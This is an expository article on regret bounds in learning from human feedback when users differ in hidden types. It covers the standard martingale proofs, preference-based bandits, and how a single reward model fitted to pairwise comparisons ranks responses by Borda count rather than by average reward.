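# Learning from feedback when preferences depend on hidden user types: what regret guarantees can and cannot promise

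## What is being learned when the people giving feedback differ in hidden ways?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output instead of a hand-written measure of success. Developers use it mainly for chatbots, but also in robotics and recommender systems. Usually, a developer collects judgements from many people, fits one function that predicts those judgements, and adjusts the system until its output scores well on that function. But the people disagree, often for reasons that aren't in the data. Researchers have studied mathematically how much less such a system satisfies people while it learns than it could have, and whether this loss fades over time. Most of their guarantees assume that all the feedback follows a single set of preferences.

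Some users of a question-answering assistant may want brief answers while others want thorough ones, without any of them saying which they prefer. The assistant then has to learn what to show from their reactions.

### The feedback loop

In each round, a user asks a question and the assistant shows one or two responses. The user rates the response if there is one, or picks the better of the two. The assistant adds the result to its log and refits its reward model, a function fitted to feedback that predicts how much people value a response or a course of action. The refitted model then guides what the assistant shows in the next round. The assistant's policy is its rule for choosing a response based on the log and the current question.

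The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle for language models: the system draws a prompt and two answers from the current policy, asks for a preference, adds it to the data, refits the reward, and updates the policy. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a version closer to a working product. Its tutoring chatbot serves users one after another, each for a short session, and shows answers to every question in two of six teaching styles. One style is a concise cheat-sheet and another is a patient step-by-step coach, so a user's choices can reflect a preference for brief or thorough answers.

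Developers of large models usually refit after a big batch of feedback, while the theory mostly treats each round separately. Either way, the system's answers affect the feedback it later receives. An assistant that settles early on brief answers collects little further evidence about thorough ones, so an early mistake can persist.

### From a choice to a reward

A comparison yields only a winner, so the learner needs an assumption that links winners to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

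Suppose a user who likes brevity values the brief answer at 1 and the thorough answer at 0. The model gives this user a probability of σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73 of picking the brief answer. In the model, the 27% of choices that go to the thorough answer are ordinary noise in human choice. Rewards of 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference enters the formula. The learner fits the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

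Suppose the rewards are swapped for a user who likes thoroughness, so that the brief answer wins only 27% of the time. A single reward model gives each answer one number, which has to serve for both users. If the two kinds of user are equally common, each answer wins half of all comparisons and the fitted rewards are equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes this outcome for two users who disagree about formal and casual replies, where the model averages the conflicting signals and satisfies neither user.

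### Hidden types and hidden states

A hidden type is an unobserved, fixed characteristic of a user that determines which reward function the user's feedback follows. The example has two types, brief and thorough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up, with one reward function per type and choices within each type following a Bradley–Terry model. The paper notes that developers often cannot observe who gave a label.

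A hidden state is broader than a hidden type, because it covers any unobserved condition that affects feedback and can change over time. A type is a state that never changes. For example, a user who always wants short answers has a type, while one who wants a short answer now because they have a train to catch is in a state. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls both hidden context, meaning any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Annotators' identities are also hidden context, because developers pool their labels anonymously.

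*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much users differ in their taste for length, using 115,396 comparisons from Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. When two responses differ in length by one standard deviation, a user with average tastes picks the longer one 60% of the time, other things equal, but an estimated 9% of users prefer the shorter one. (On the Bradley–Terry scale, the taste for length has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30.) These estimates describe a continuum of tastes, so the two-type assistant is a simplification. The preference for length also depends on the prompt, and on some kinds of prompt the longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 66%.

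In the Arena estimates, Fradkin and colleagues treat every comparison as independent, and they acknowledge that some of the measured spread may come from one person's tastes shifting between comparisons. Data of this kind show that feedback varies for unrecorded reasons, but not whether those reasons are types or temporary states.

Studies that follow individual users are limited by how little data they have on each one. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley–Terry fits and 0.43 using Elo scores, the rating method used in chess. Such a large gap between two ways of scoring the same votes suggests that some of the apparent disagreement is estimation noise.

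### Regret and the benchmark

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over T rounds compared with a stated benchmark policy, such as the best single policy on average or the best policy for each type. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, explain that regret suits a deployed system because its users should be satisfied while the system is still improving. Regret includes the losses made during learning, which a measure of only the final policy would ignore.

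Theorems usually state how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and its average per round tends to zero. For example, regret of order √T means a total loss of about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average falls to about 0.001 after a million rounds. When regret is of order T, the loss per round never shrinks. A learner that loses 0.3 in every round has lost 3,000 after 10,000 rounds.

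The phrase "of order" omits a constant that can be large, so sublinear regret is a guarantee only about the long run. After 10,000 rounds, a learner whose regret is 50√T has lost 5,000, while the learner that loses 0.3 every round has lost 3,000. The first learner pulls ahead only after about 28,000 rounds.

A regret figure is meaningful only once the benchmark is fixed. Suppose 70% of users want brief answers and 30% want thorough ones, and that a user gets reward 1 from the style they want and 0 from the other. An assistant that always answers briefly earns 0.7 per round on average. No policy that gives everyone the same style does better, so the assistant has zero expected regret against the best single policy. Giving each type its preferred style would earn 1 per round. Against that benchmark, the same assistant has an expected regret of 3,000 after 10,000 rounds, all of it from users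 who want thorough answers. Choosing between these benchmarks requires a judgment, outside the mathematics, about whose satisfaction should count.

When feedback comes from comparisons, the user has to look at both options, so dueling regret counts the loss from both. If the assistant shows a brief and a thorough answer to someone who wants brevity, the comparison is informative, but the user gets one answer they did not want. Kausik and colleagues average the two losses, which gives this round a regret of 0.5, while Puech and colleagues add them, which gives 1. Puech and colleagues also require two different styles on every question, so even a policy with perfect knowledge of the user keeps incurring regret from the second-best answer. They therefore report regret above this unavoidable minimum as well.

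### Three ways for a hidden condition to enter the loop

A hidden difference between users can do quite different things to a learner, depending on how long it lasts and what causes it.

**Every label comes from a new user, or from one the assistant cannot recognize.** Each round draws a user at random from the population, and that user's type adds randomness around the population average. The assistant can learn about the next user from earlier choices only by learning about the population as a whole. It will therefore not know the current user's type, however much feedback it has collected.

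**The same user or state persists over many rounds.** *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) studies this setting, in which the hidden state changes only when a new user or session begins. A session with the tutoring chatbot lasts 24 questions, while a personal assistant might keep one user for years. Persistence makes learning about the individual worthwhile. In a simulation that Fradkin and colleagues based on their Arena estimates, a system that learned each user's tastes from 40 pairwise choices captured 58% of the extra benefit that full knowledge of those tastes would have brought.

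Hidden types also cause trouble because they persist across rounds. A reward model fitted to the whole population overrates thorough answers for a user who wants brevity, and it keeps erring in the same direction for as long as that user stays. The assistant's choices also depend on the user's earlier feedback, which depends on the unrecorded type. The standard proof of low regret requires errors that average to zero given the record so far (a martingale property), and that condition can fail here.

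**The interaction produces the state.** Kausik and colleagues give the example of a person reading a model's text, whose assessment may swing between opposing sentiments from one part to the next. In their framework, the person's internal state at each step is drawn from a distribution that depends on everything before it, including what the system did. For example, a user might start with no strong view about length, then lose patience after three long answers in a row and begin to reward short ones. The assistant's policy created that preference, and a different policy would have left the user in a different state. Regret therefore has to compare the learner with what would have happened under the benchmark policy from the start, including the states the user would have been in.

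### Where the formal study came from

The mathematics began with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's payoff. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) replaced the payoff with a comparison between two options. Its motivating case was a search engine choosing among several ranking methods by watching which results people click. It interpreted regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best option to the ones shown. The problem therefore allowed for differences between users from the beginning, but combined them into one win probability for each pair of options, assumed to be constant over time. That assumption fits a stream of new users well, but fits poorly when one user stays for a hundred rounds and the system adapts to them.

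Maillard and Mannor developed a theory of hidden types in *Latent Bandits* (2014). They considered a recommender system that, for privacy reasons, lacks facts such as a client's gender or salary, and they grouped clients into clusters that share the same reward distributions. Hong and colleagues then studied the case where the system has already learned from past data how each hidden state responds and only has to find out which state is present. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) defines the hidden states by how they rank the available actions. In most of this work, the learner observes a numerical reward after each action, which gives more information than a comparison.

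Regret theory for RLHF has studied learning from comparisons but has mostly left out hidden user types. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* reports regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that fits a single reward model to all the preferences collected so far, with rewards linear in known features. In April 2024, Park, Liu and colleagues wrote in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that they knew of no earlier theoretical guarantees for users with differing rewards, apart from two independent papers that had just appeared. As recently as 2026, Shi, Liang and colleagues wrote in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that regret theory often assumes labels are generated consistently from one ground-truth objective.

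Their own paper relaxes the assumption but keeps the single objective. Each source of feedback may deviate from an ideal set of preferences, and the regret bound grows with the total deviation. For the assistant, this means treating one type as the ideal and the other as a source of error. If brevity is the ideal, a user who wants thoroughness chooses the brief answer 27% of the time when the ideal rate is 73%, a deviation of 0.46 in every round that compares the two styles. Over 10,000 such rounds, the total is about 4,600. Both the total and the bound grow in proportion to T.

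## How does the standard regret proof work?

Most proofs of √T regret use the same argument. The assistant keeps a set of reward functions that fit the feedback so far and shows the response with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret in each round is then at most its uncertainty about the response it shows, and showing that response reduces the uncertainty. The argument is simplest when all users have the same type and rate one response at a time.

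### Fair bets and the record

Suppose a gambler bets on flips of a fair coin, winning the stake on heads and losing it on tails. The gambler can use past results to set the next stake, for example by doubling it after a loss. The results are then dependent, because a loss makes the next bet bigger. But each bet still has an expected value of zero, given everything the gambler knows when placing it.

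A filtration is the growing record of what counts as known at each round. In this game, the record just before a flip contains all earlier flips and all stakes up to and including the current one. A martingale difference is an error (here, a payoff) that has an expected value of zero given everything recorded before it, and that is added to the record by the next round. The gambler's total winnings are a sum of martingale differences, which tends to stay small relative to the stakes, whatever rule the gambler uses to set them.

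It is not enough for each payoff to average zero before the game starts. Suppose the gambler draws the coin from a bag of two, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. The first flip has an expected payoff of zero. After one head, the coin is probably the one that favors heads, so the next flip has an expected payoff of 0.16 per unit staked. The payoffs are therefore not martingale differences. A user's persistent hidden type can affect feedback errors in the same way.

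### The setting and three conditions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), proved the version of the argument that much later work builds on. A vector of d known features, such as length or number of examples, describes each response. In round t, the assistant shows a response with features X_t and receives the rating

Y_t = X_tᵀθ + η_t,

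where θ is an unknown vector of weights and η_t is the error. The benchmark knows θ and always shows the available response with the highest average rating.

The proof rests on three conditions:

1. **The errors are martingale differences.** Given the record, including the response on display, the expected error is zero.
2. **The true mean feedback lies in the fitted class.** Here, some weight vector θ gives the correct average rating for every response.
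3. **The benchmark is stated in that same mean.** The reward that regret counts is the average rating that the assistant is estimating.

The proof also assumes that the feature vectors have length at most L, that θ has length at most M (with M at least 1), and that average ratings lie between −1 and 1. The errors must be sub-Gaussian given the record, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Ratings of 0 or 1 satisfy this with R = 1/2.

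### From ratings to a confidence set

The assistant estimates θ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ times the squared length of the weights. The calculation uses the regularized Gram matrix

V_t = λI + Σ X_s X_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all rounds s before t. This matrix is large in directions of feature space that the assistant has tried often. The estimate is θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ X_s Y_s. Substituting the formula for the ratings gives

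θ̂_t − θ = V_t⁻¹ S_t − λV_t⁻¹θ, with S_t = Σ η_s X_s.

The first term is accumulated noise, and the second is a small bias from the penalty. The fitted-class condition rules out a third term. If no linear prediction matched the average ratings, leaving a gap m_s for the response in round s, the error would also contain V_t⁻¹ Σ m_s X_s, which need not shrink as data accumulate. Such gaps arise, for example, when a model with one reward per response has to fit users who disagree.

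The noise sum S_t has the same form as the gambler's winnings, with the errors as coin flips and the feature vectors as stakes. The assistant's stakes, like the gambler's, depend on the past, because a lucky early rating leads the assistant to show similar responses again. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers contained mistaken proofs because they overlooked this dependence.

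Their self-normalized bound deals with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in all rounds at once:

S_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ S_t ≤ 2R² log( √(det V_t / λᵈ) / δ ).

The name comes from weighting the noise by V_t⁻¹, a matrix built from the same responses as the noise sum. For example, suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for every response, with λ = 1 and R = 1/2. After 99 ratings, V_t = 100. The noise sum is typically about 5, and the bound with δ = 0.05 keeps it below 16.3, so the noise moves the estimated average rating by at most 16.3/100 = 0.163.

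The proof of the bound also uses a gambler. Fix a direction u in feature space and imagine someone who starts with wealth 1 and bets that the errors lean in that direction. In each round, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

exp( η_s uᵀX_s / R − (uᵀX_s)² / 2 ).

Because the errors are martingale differences with sub-Gaussian tails, the expected value of this factor is at most 1. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1, and the chance that the actual wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Averaging over directions u drawn from a normal distribution gives the bound above. The proof uses the martingale condition only to bound the expected factor. If the errors had a bias that could be predicted from the record, the expected factor could exceed 1 in every round, and the argument would fail. The argument works for any filtration in which the response is on the record before the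 error and the error is on it one round later.

The result is a confidence set around the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy (θ̂_t − θ)ᵀ V_t (θ̂_t − θ) ≤ β_t in every round, where

√β_t = R √( 2 log( √(det V_t / λᵈ) / δ ) ) + √λ M.

The radius grows slowly, with β_t at most of order d log t.

### From the confidence set to regret

The assistant now considers every available response together with every weight vector in the confidence set. It picks the pair with the highest predicted reward and shows that response. This rule is called optimism, and it amounts to giving each response x the score

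xᵀθ̂_t + √β_t u_t(x), where u_t(x) = √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

The second term is a bonus for responses the assistant knows little about.

Let b_t be the features of the benchmark's response and θ̃_t the weight vector in the winning pair. The pair (b_t, θ) was also a candidate, so b_tᵀθ ≤ X_tᵀθ̃_t. The regret in this round is therefore at most X_tᵀ(θ̃_t − θ). Both weight vectors lie in the confidence set, so this is at most 2√β_t u_t(X_t). This bound doesn't depend on b_t, so the assistant need not ever have shown the benchmark's response. The argument uses the benchmark condition, because b_t has to be the best response under the same θ that the regression estimates. If regret were measured with a different reward, a confidence set for θ would not bound it.

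Rules other than optimism also work. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) analyzes an assistant that draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs and shows the best response under that function. Given the record, this response has the same probability distribution as the truly best one. Regret is again bounded by uncertainty about the responses the assistant shows, but the guarantee holds only on average over the prior distribution of reward functions.

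The uncertainties still have to be added up. Showing X_t multiplies the determinant of V_t by 1 + u_t(X_t)², so a surprising response increases it a lot and a familiar one hardly at all. But the determinant can reach at most (λ + TL²/d)ᵈ after T rounds. The elliptical potential lemma follows:

Σ min(1, u_t(X_t)²) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)).

In the one-feature example, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and after 10,000 rounds they add up to only 9.8. The lemma involves no probability and holds for any sequence of responses, so it still applies when user types are hidden.

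Combining the steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for λ at least 1,

regret after T rounds ≤ √( 8 β_T T d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)) ).

Since β_T is of order d log T, the regret bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. With two features, L = M = λ = 1, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4,000 after 10,000 rounds and about 56,000 after a million. That averages 0.40 and 0.056 per round, respectively, and the largest possible loss in a round is 2.

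Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also proved that the assistant can wait to update its choice of weights until the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C. It then updates only about log T times, and the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of √(1 + C). Developers who refit in batches can therefore keep much the same guarantee, as long as early batches are small. In one simulation, a version that updated rarely had similar regret with about 350 times less computation.

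Second, if the best response always beats the second best by at least Δ, regret grows only like (log T)²/Δ for a fixed number of features. The regret r_t in any round is then either zero or at least Δ, so r_t ≤ r_t²/Δ. The potential lemma shows that the sum of squared regrets grows at most logarithmically, apart from the factor β_T.

### Beyond linear rewards: the eluder dimension

Real reward models are not linear in a few known features. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) extends the proof to any known class F of bounded reward functions. The assistant finds the function in F with the smallest squared prediction error and keeps all functions whose predictions for past responses are close to that function's. The width of this set at a response is the largest difference between the rewards that any two functions in the set predict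 for it. As before, regret in a round is at most the width at the response the assistant shows.

The same three conditions also apply here. The errors must have mean zero given the record, the true mean reward must be a function in F, and the benchmark must maximize that function. The function can take prompts and other recorded facts about the user as inputs, but not an unrecorded type.

A general class has no Gram matrix to limit the total uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,000 response styles and the user likes exactly one of them. Each failure rules out only one style, so the assistant should expect about 500 failures before it finds the right one. Prediction is easy here, since a model that predicts "dislike" for every style is right 99.9% of the time. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples, is only 1, so we need a different measure to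 bound regret.

Russo and Van Roy's measure depends on whether past responses settle the value of a new one. A response a is ε-dependent on earlier responses a₁, …, aₙ if any two functions f and g in F with

√( Σ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(a) − g(a) ≤ ε. Otherwise, a is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every response is ε′-independent of the ones before it. It measures how many times the class can surprise a learner that has already fitted the past data. In the example with 1,000 styles, it is 1,000. (The name comes from Russo and Van Roy's picture of a politician trying to elude reporters. Everything she tells them must be new information, and the question is how long she can go on before they pin down her position.)

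Russo and Van Roy showed that the width at the chosen response exceeds ε in at most

(4β_T/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at scale ε)

of the T rounds, where β_T is again the squared radius of the confidence set. With β_T = 10 and an eluder dimension of 5, for example, the width exceeds 0.1 in at most 20,005 rounds. Adding up the widths gives regret of order

√( eluder dimension × log covering number × T ),

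up to logarithms. The covering number is how many functions it takes to approximate every function in F closely, and it reflects the risk of overfitting. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension and the log covering number are both of order d up to logarithms, which recovers the d√T bound.

### Carrying the proof over to comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, response x wins a comparison with x′ with probability σ(f(x) − f(x′)), where f is the true reward function. The error is now the outcome (1 or 0) minus this probability, and with one type of user it is still a martingale difference. The assistant usually fits f by maximum likelihood instead of least squares.

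The first difficulty is that the proof divides by the slope of the logistic function σ to turn an error in a win rate into an error in a reward difference. This slope is 1/4 when two responses are equally good, but nearly zero when one is much better. A reward difference of 9 gives a win probability of 0.99988, while a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, so the two are hard to distinguish from comparisons. The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs of responses. It is about 5 if reward differences never exceed 1, as in the brief-and-thorough example, but about 22,000 if they reach 10.

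The second difficulty is that, with comparisons, the assistant can lose reward without learning how to avoid the loss. In the rating proof, the same vector X_t appears in the regret and in the update to V_t, so every response that adds regret is also informative. In comparisons, the update depends on the difference x − x′, while dueling regret counts the loss on both responses. An assistant that shows two equally thorough answers to a user who wants brevity loses reward on both and learns nothing about length. The potential lemma still limits the total uncertainty about differences, but that limit alone no longer bounds regret.

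Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) noted this mismatch in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that the usual martingale analysis would not readily extend to preferences. They studied tasks in which a user compares two sequences of actions. Their proof instead compares the squared regret in each round with the information gained about the best policy. With m states and A actions, regret on both sequences, relative to the optimal policy, is of order m√(AT log A). This guarantee is asymptotic and averages over a prior. It assumes one set of rewards and a win probability that is linear, not logistic, in the reward difference.

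### Current bounds for preference feedback

Some later proofs avoid the mismatch by converting dueling regret into ordinary regret. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, instead choose the two responses together. Their algorithm, GINOP, shows the pair that maximizes

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where f̂ is the fitted reward function and ω(x, x′) is the largest disagreement about the difference in reward among functions that still fit the data.

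This rule makes the average regret of the two responses at most ω(x, x′). To see why, let b be the best response. Since the assistant preferred the pair (x, x′) to the pair (b, x′), the estimated advantage of b over x is at most ω(x, x′) − ω(b, x′). The true advantage can be larger than the estimate by at most ω(b, x). The regret of x is therefore at most

ω(x, x′) + ω(b, x) − ω(b, x′).

The same argument for x′ gives this expression with the last two terms swapped, so those terms cancel in the average. Regret is then at most ω, the uncertainty about the difference, which the comparison reduces. If the assistant shows the same response twice, ω is zero, so that response must be optimal as long as the confidence set contains the true function.

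For linear rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtain regret of order d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier algorithms had bounds of order κd√T. The d√T term matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can improve its dependence on d and T by more than logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also prove a bound for general reward classes, using a version of the eluder dimension adapted to the slope of the logistic function. All these results assume that a single reward function in a known class generates every choice. The benchmark policy shows the best response under that function twice.

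The κd³ term can dominate for a long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features and κ = 5, the √T term overtakes it only after about 250,000 rounds. With κ = 22,000, this takes about 5 trillion rounds, although the new bound is smaller than the old one after about 10,000. In simulations with ten features and 30 options, however, GINOP already had lower regret than three earlier algorithms over 2,000 rounds.

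Other recent work proves regret of order log T by changing the objective. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model before training on feedback. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the response probabilities have changed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, include this penalty in both the assistant's objective and the benchmark's. They show that the assistant can then act on its current best fit, without optimism.

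With the penalty, every candidate for the best policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference policy, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The assistant therefore never stops trying any response that the reference policy gives, and it explores without a bonus. The regret bound is of order

e^η × eluder dimension × log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate preference functions. This result does not require the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes one preference function, from a known finite class, that gives the win probability for any prompt and pair of responses. Wu and colleagues also obtain log T regret under the Bradley–Terry model with one reward function.

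These bounds are not directly comparable with the √T bounds, because the benchmark is weaker. Suppose the reference policy gives brief and thorough answers equally often, all users want brief ones, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With η = 1, the best policy under the Bradley–Terry version of the penalized objective gives the brief answer only 73% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, it earns about 2,700 less reward than always answering briefly, and none of that shortfall counts as regret. Wu and colleagues also measure regret only for the learned policy, so they don't count reward lost on the second response in each comparison, which comes from the reference policy. Raising η weakens the penalty and brings the benchmark closer to always answering briefly, but it also increases the factor e^η, which is about 22,000 at η = 10.

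*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such fast rates do not depend on the KL penalty. For any strongly convex penalty, the loss from acting on the current fit is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the errors sum to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while their squares sum to about 10. The bound resembles the earlier result for a fixed gap Δ, where regret was also at most proportional to Δ².

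Their regret bound is of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C, up to further logarithmic factors, where C measures how well the available responses cover all directions in feature space. They measure regret against a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the penalties are included. Their model allows cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But one matrix determines the win probabilities for everyone, so two users who see the same prompt and the same pair of answers must have the same chance of choosing each one.

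## What does a single reward model learn when each label comes from a new user?

Suppose that every label comes from a different user, picked at random from the population. The record then contains no information about the next user's type, so the chance that the next user prefers response A to response B is the same in every round. That chance is the population's win rate,

p(A, B) = E_z[ σ(r_z(A) − r_z(B)) ],

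where z is the user's hidden type, r_z is that type's reward function, and E_z averages over the types in the population.

The error in a round is the outcome (1 or 0) minus this win rate. The assistant picks the pair before it meets the user, so the expected error given the record is zero, and the errors are martingale differences, as they are with a single type. In the example with a bag of two coins, the gambler now puts the coin back and draws again before every flip. The gambler learns nothing about the next coin from a head, so every bet is fair. Hidden types also do not make the labels noisier, because an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.48 has the same variance whether all users are alike or the population is split into types.

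The first condition of the standard proof therefore holds. The other two concern what the win rate measures, and they can fail.

### Averaging logistic curves

Suppose 30% of users value A over B by 4, and the other 70% value B over A by 1. On average, A is better by

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

If a single reward function with a gap of 0.5 governed every choice, A would win σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of comparisons. Its actual win rate is

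0.3 × σ(4) + 0.7 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.483.

A loses more often than it wins because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 1 moves a user's choice probability 23 percentage points away from an even split, while a gap of 4 moves it only 48 points. Each minority user's preference is four times as strong as a majority user's but affects the win rate only about twice as much.

A learner that follows the win rate settles on B. Compared with always showing A, it loses 0.5 per round, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, and more data only make it more certain of B. (The benchmark here is average reward, which may not be the right aim.)

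With only two responses, a reward model with a gap of log(0.483/0.517) ≈ −0.07 reproduces the win rate exactly, so the true mean feedback lies in the fitted class. The condition on the benchmark fails, because the fitted reward is not the average reward used to measure regret.

With three or more responses, the fitted class usually fails as well. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. One of their examples has two equally common types with these rewards:

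| | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this population, response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%. To match these two win rates, a reward model must give response 1 a reward 0.22 higher than response 2's. That implies response 1 wins 55% of their direct comparisons, but it actually wins 49.8%. No set of three rewards can therefore reproduce all three win rates, however much data the learner collects.

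Shirali and colleagues also give an approximation for how far disagreement shifts a win rate. If the reward gap between two responses has mean m and variance v across users, the win rate is roughly

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) v,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. This derivative is negative when m is positive, so disagreement lowers the win rate of the response with the higher average reward. In the 30/70 example, m is 0.5 and v is 5.25. The approximation gives 47.1%, close to the true 48.3%.

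The shift can also be tiny. With the spread of tastes for length estimated from Arena, disagreement lowers the longer response's win rate from 59.6% to 59.4%. A reversal requires a minority with strong preferences and a majority with milder opposite preferences. Whether one happens also depends on how random the choices are. If every gap in the 30/70 example were half as large, A would win 52.9% of comparisons, because small gaps fall on the nearly straight part of the curve.

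### Why ratings can be safer

Numerical ratings avoid the problem when they are linear in reward. Suppose each user's rating of a response is their own reward for it plus zero-mean noise. The expected rating over the population then equals the average reward. If the minority rates A at 4 and B at 0, and the majority rates A at 0 and B at 1, the average ratings are 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so the learner correctly finds A ahead by 0.5.

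Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, least-squares regression on such ratings recovers the average reward of every response. If each type's reward is linear in known features, with weights θ_z, the average reward is also linear, with weights E[θ_z]. All three conditions of the regret proof still hold, so regret against the single policy that is best on average is again of order d√T.

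Differences between types only add noise. In the example, ratings of A range from 0 to 4, so the noise parameter R rises from 1/2 to 2 even if users make no other errors. This widens the confidence set but doesn't change the rate.

The result depends on the rating scale. If users give a thumbs-up with probability σ(r), the logistic curve reintroduces the bias. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that averaging would be harmless if the probability of some observed choice were linear in reward. For example, if each user voted for one response with probability equal to its reward, the vote totals would estimate total reward without bias. The same holds for comparisons if the win probability is linear in the reward difference, as in Novoseller and colleagues' analysis of dueling posterior sampling.

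### The fitted ranking is a Borda count

If a single reward model does not learn average reward, what does it learn? Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. With n responses, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where the sum runs over all responses, and a comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2.

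The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any reward. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward is higher for a than for b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof uses the condition for the best fit. When the fit is optimal, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged to first order, which means that

Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

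for every response a, where r̂ is the fitted reward. The model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each response, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is an increasing function of r̂(a), and it is the same function for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher fitted reward. A standard penalty on large rewards adds another increasing term to the left side and doesn't affect the argument.

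In the example with three responses, the Borda counts are 0.524, 0.507 and 0.468. The fitted model therefore ranks response 1 first, although response 2 has the highest average reward. The assistant again loses 0.5 per round.

In the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the Borda count is also a response's average percentile in users' own rankings. The model assumes that a user in a given hidden context always picks the response with the higher reward, and it treats any randomness in choice as hidden context. The Borda count depends on how many alternatives a response beats for each user, but not by how much.

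The paper gives the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. Average reward favors including information about the grant, while the Borda count favors leaving it out because it gives less weight to extreme preferences. This can also be an advantage, and the paper warns that catering to users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

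Siththaranjan and colleagues show by example that the fitted model can rank some pair of responses incorrectly even when most feedback favors the response with the higher average reward in every pair. They also show that the fitted ranking is correct if, roughly, users' deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. A response that divides users more sharply than others violates this condition.

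Borda counts can favor compromises that few users want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the fitted model ranks them first.

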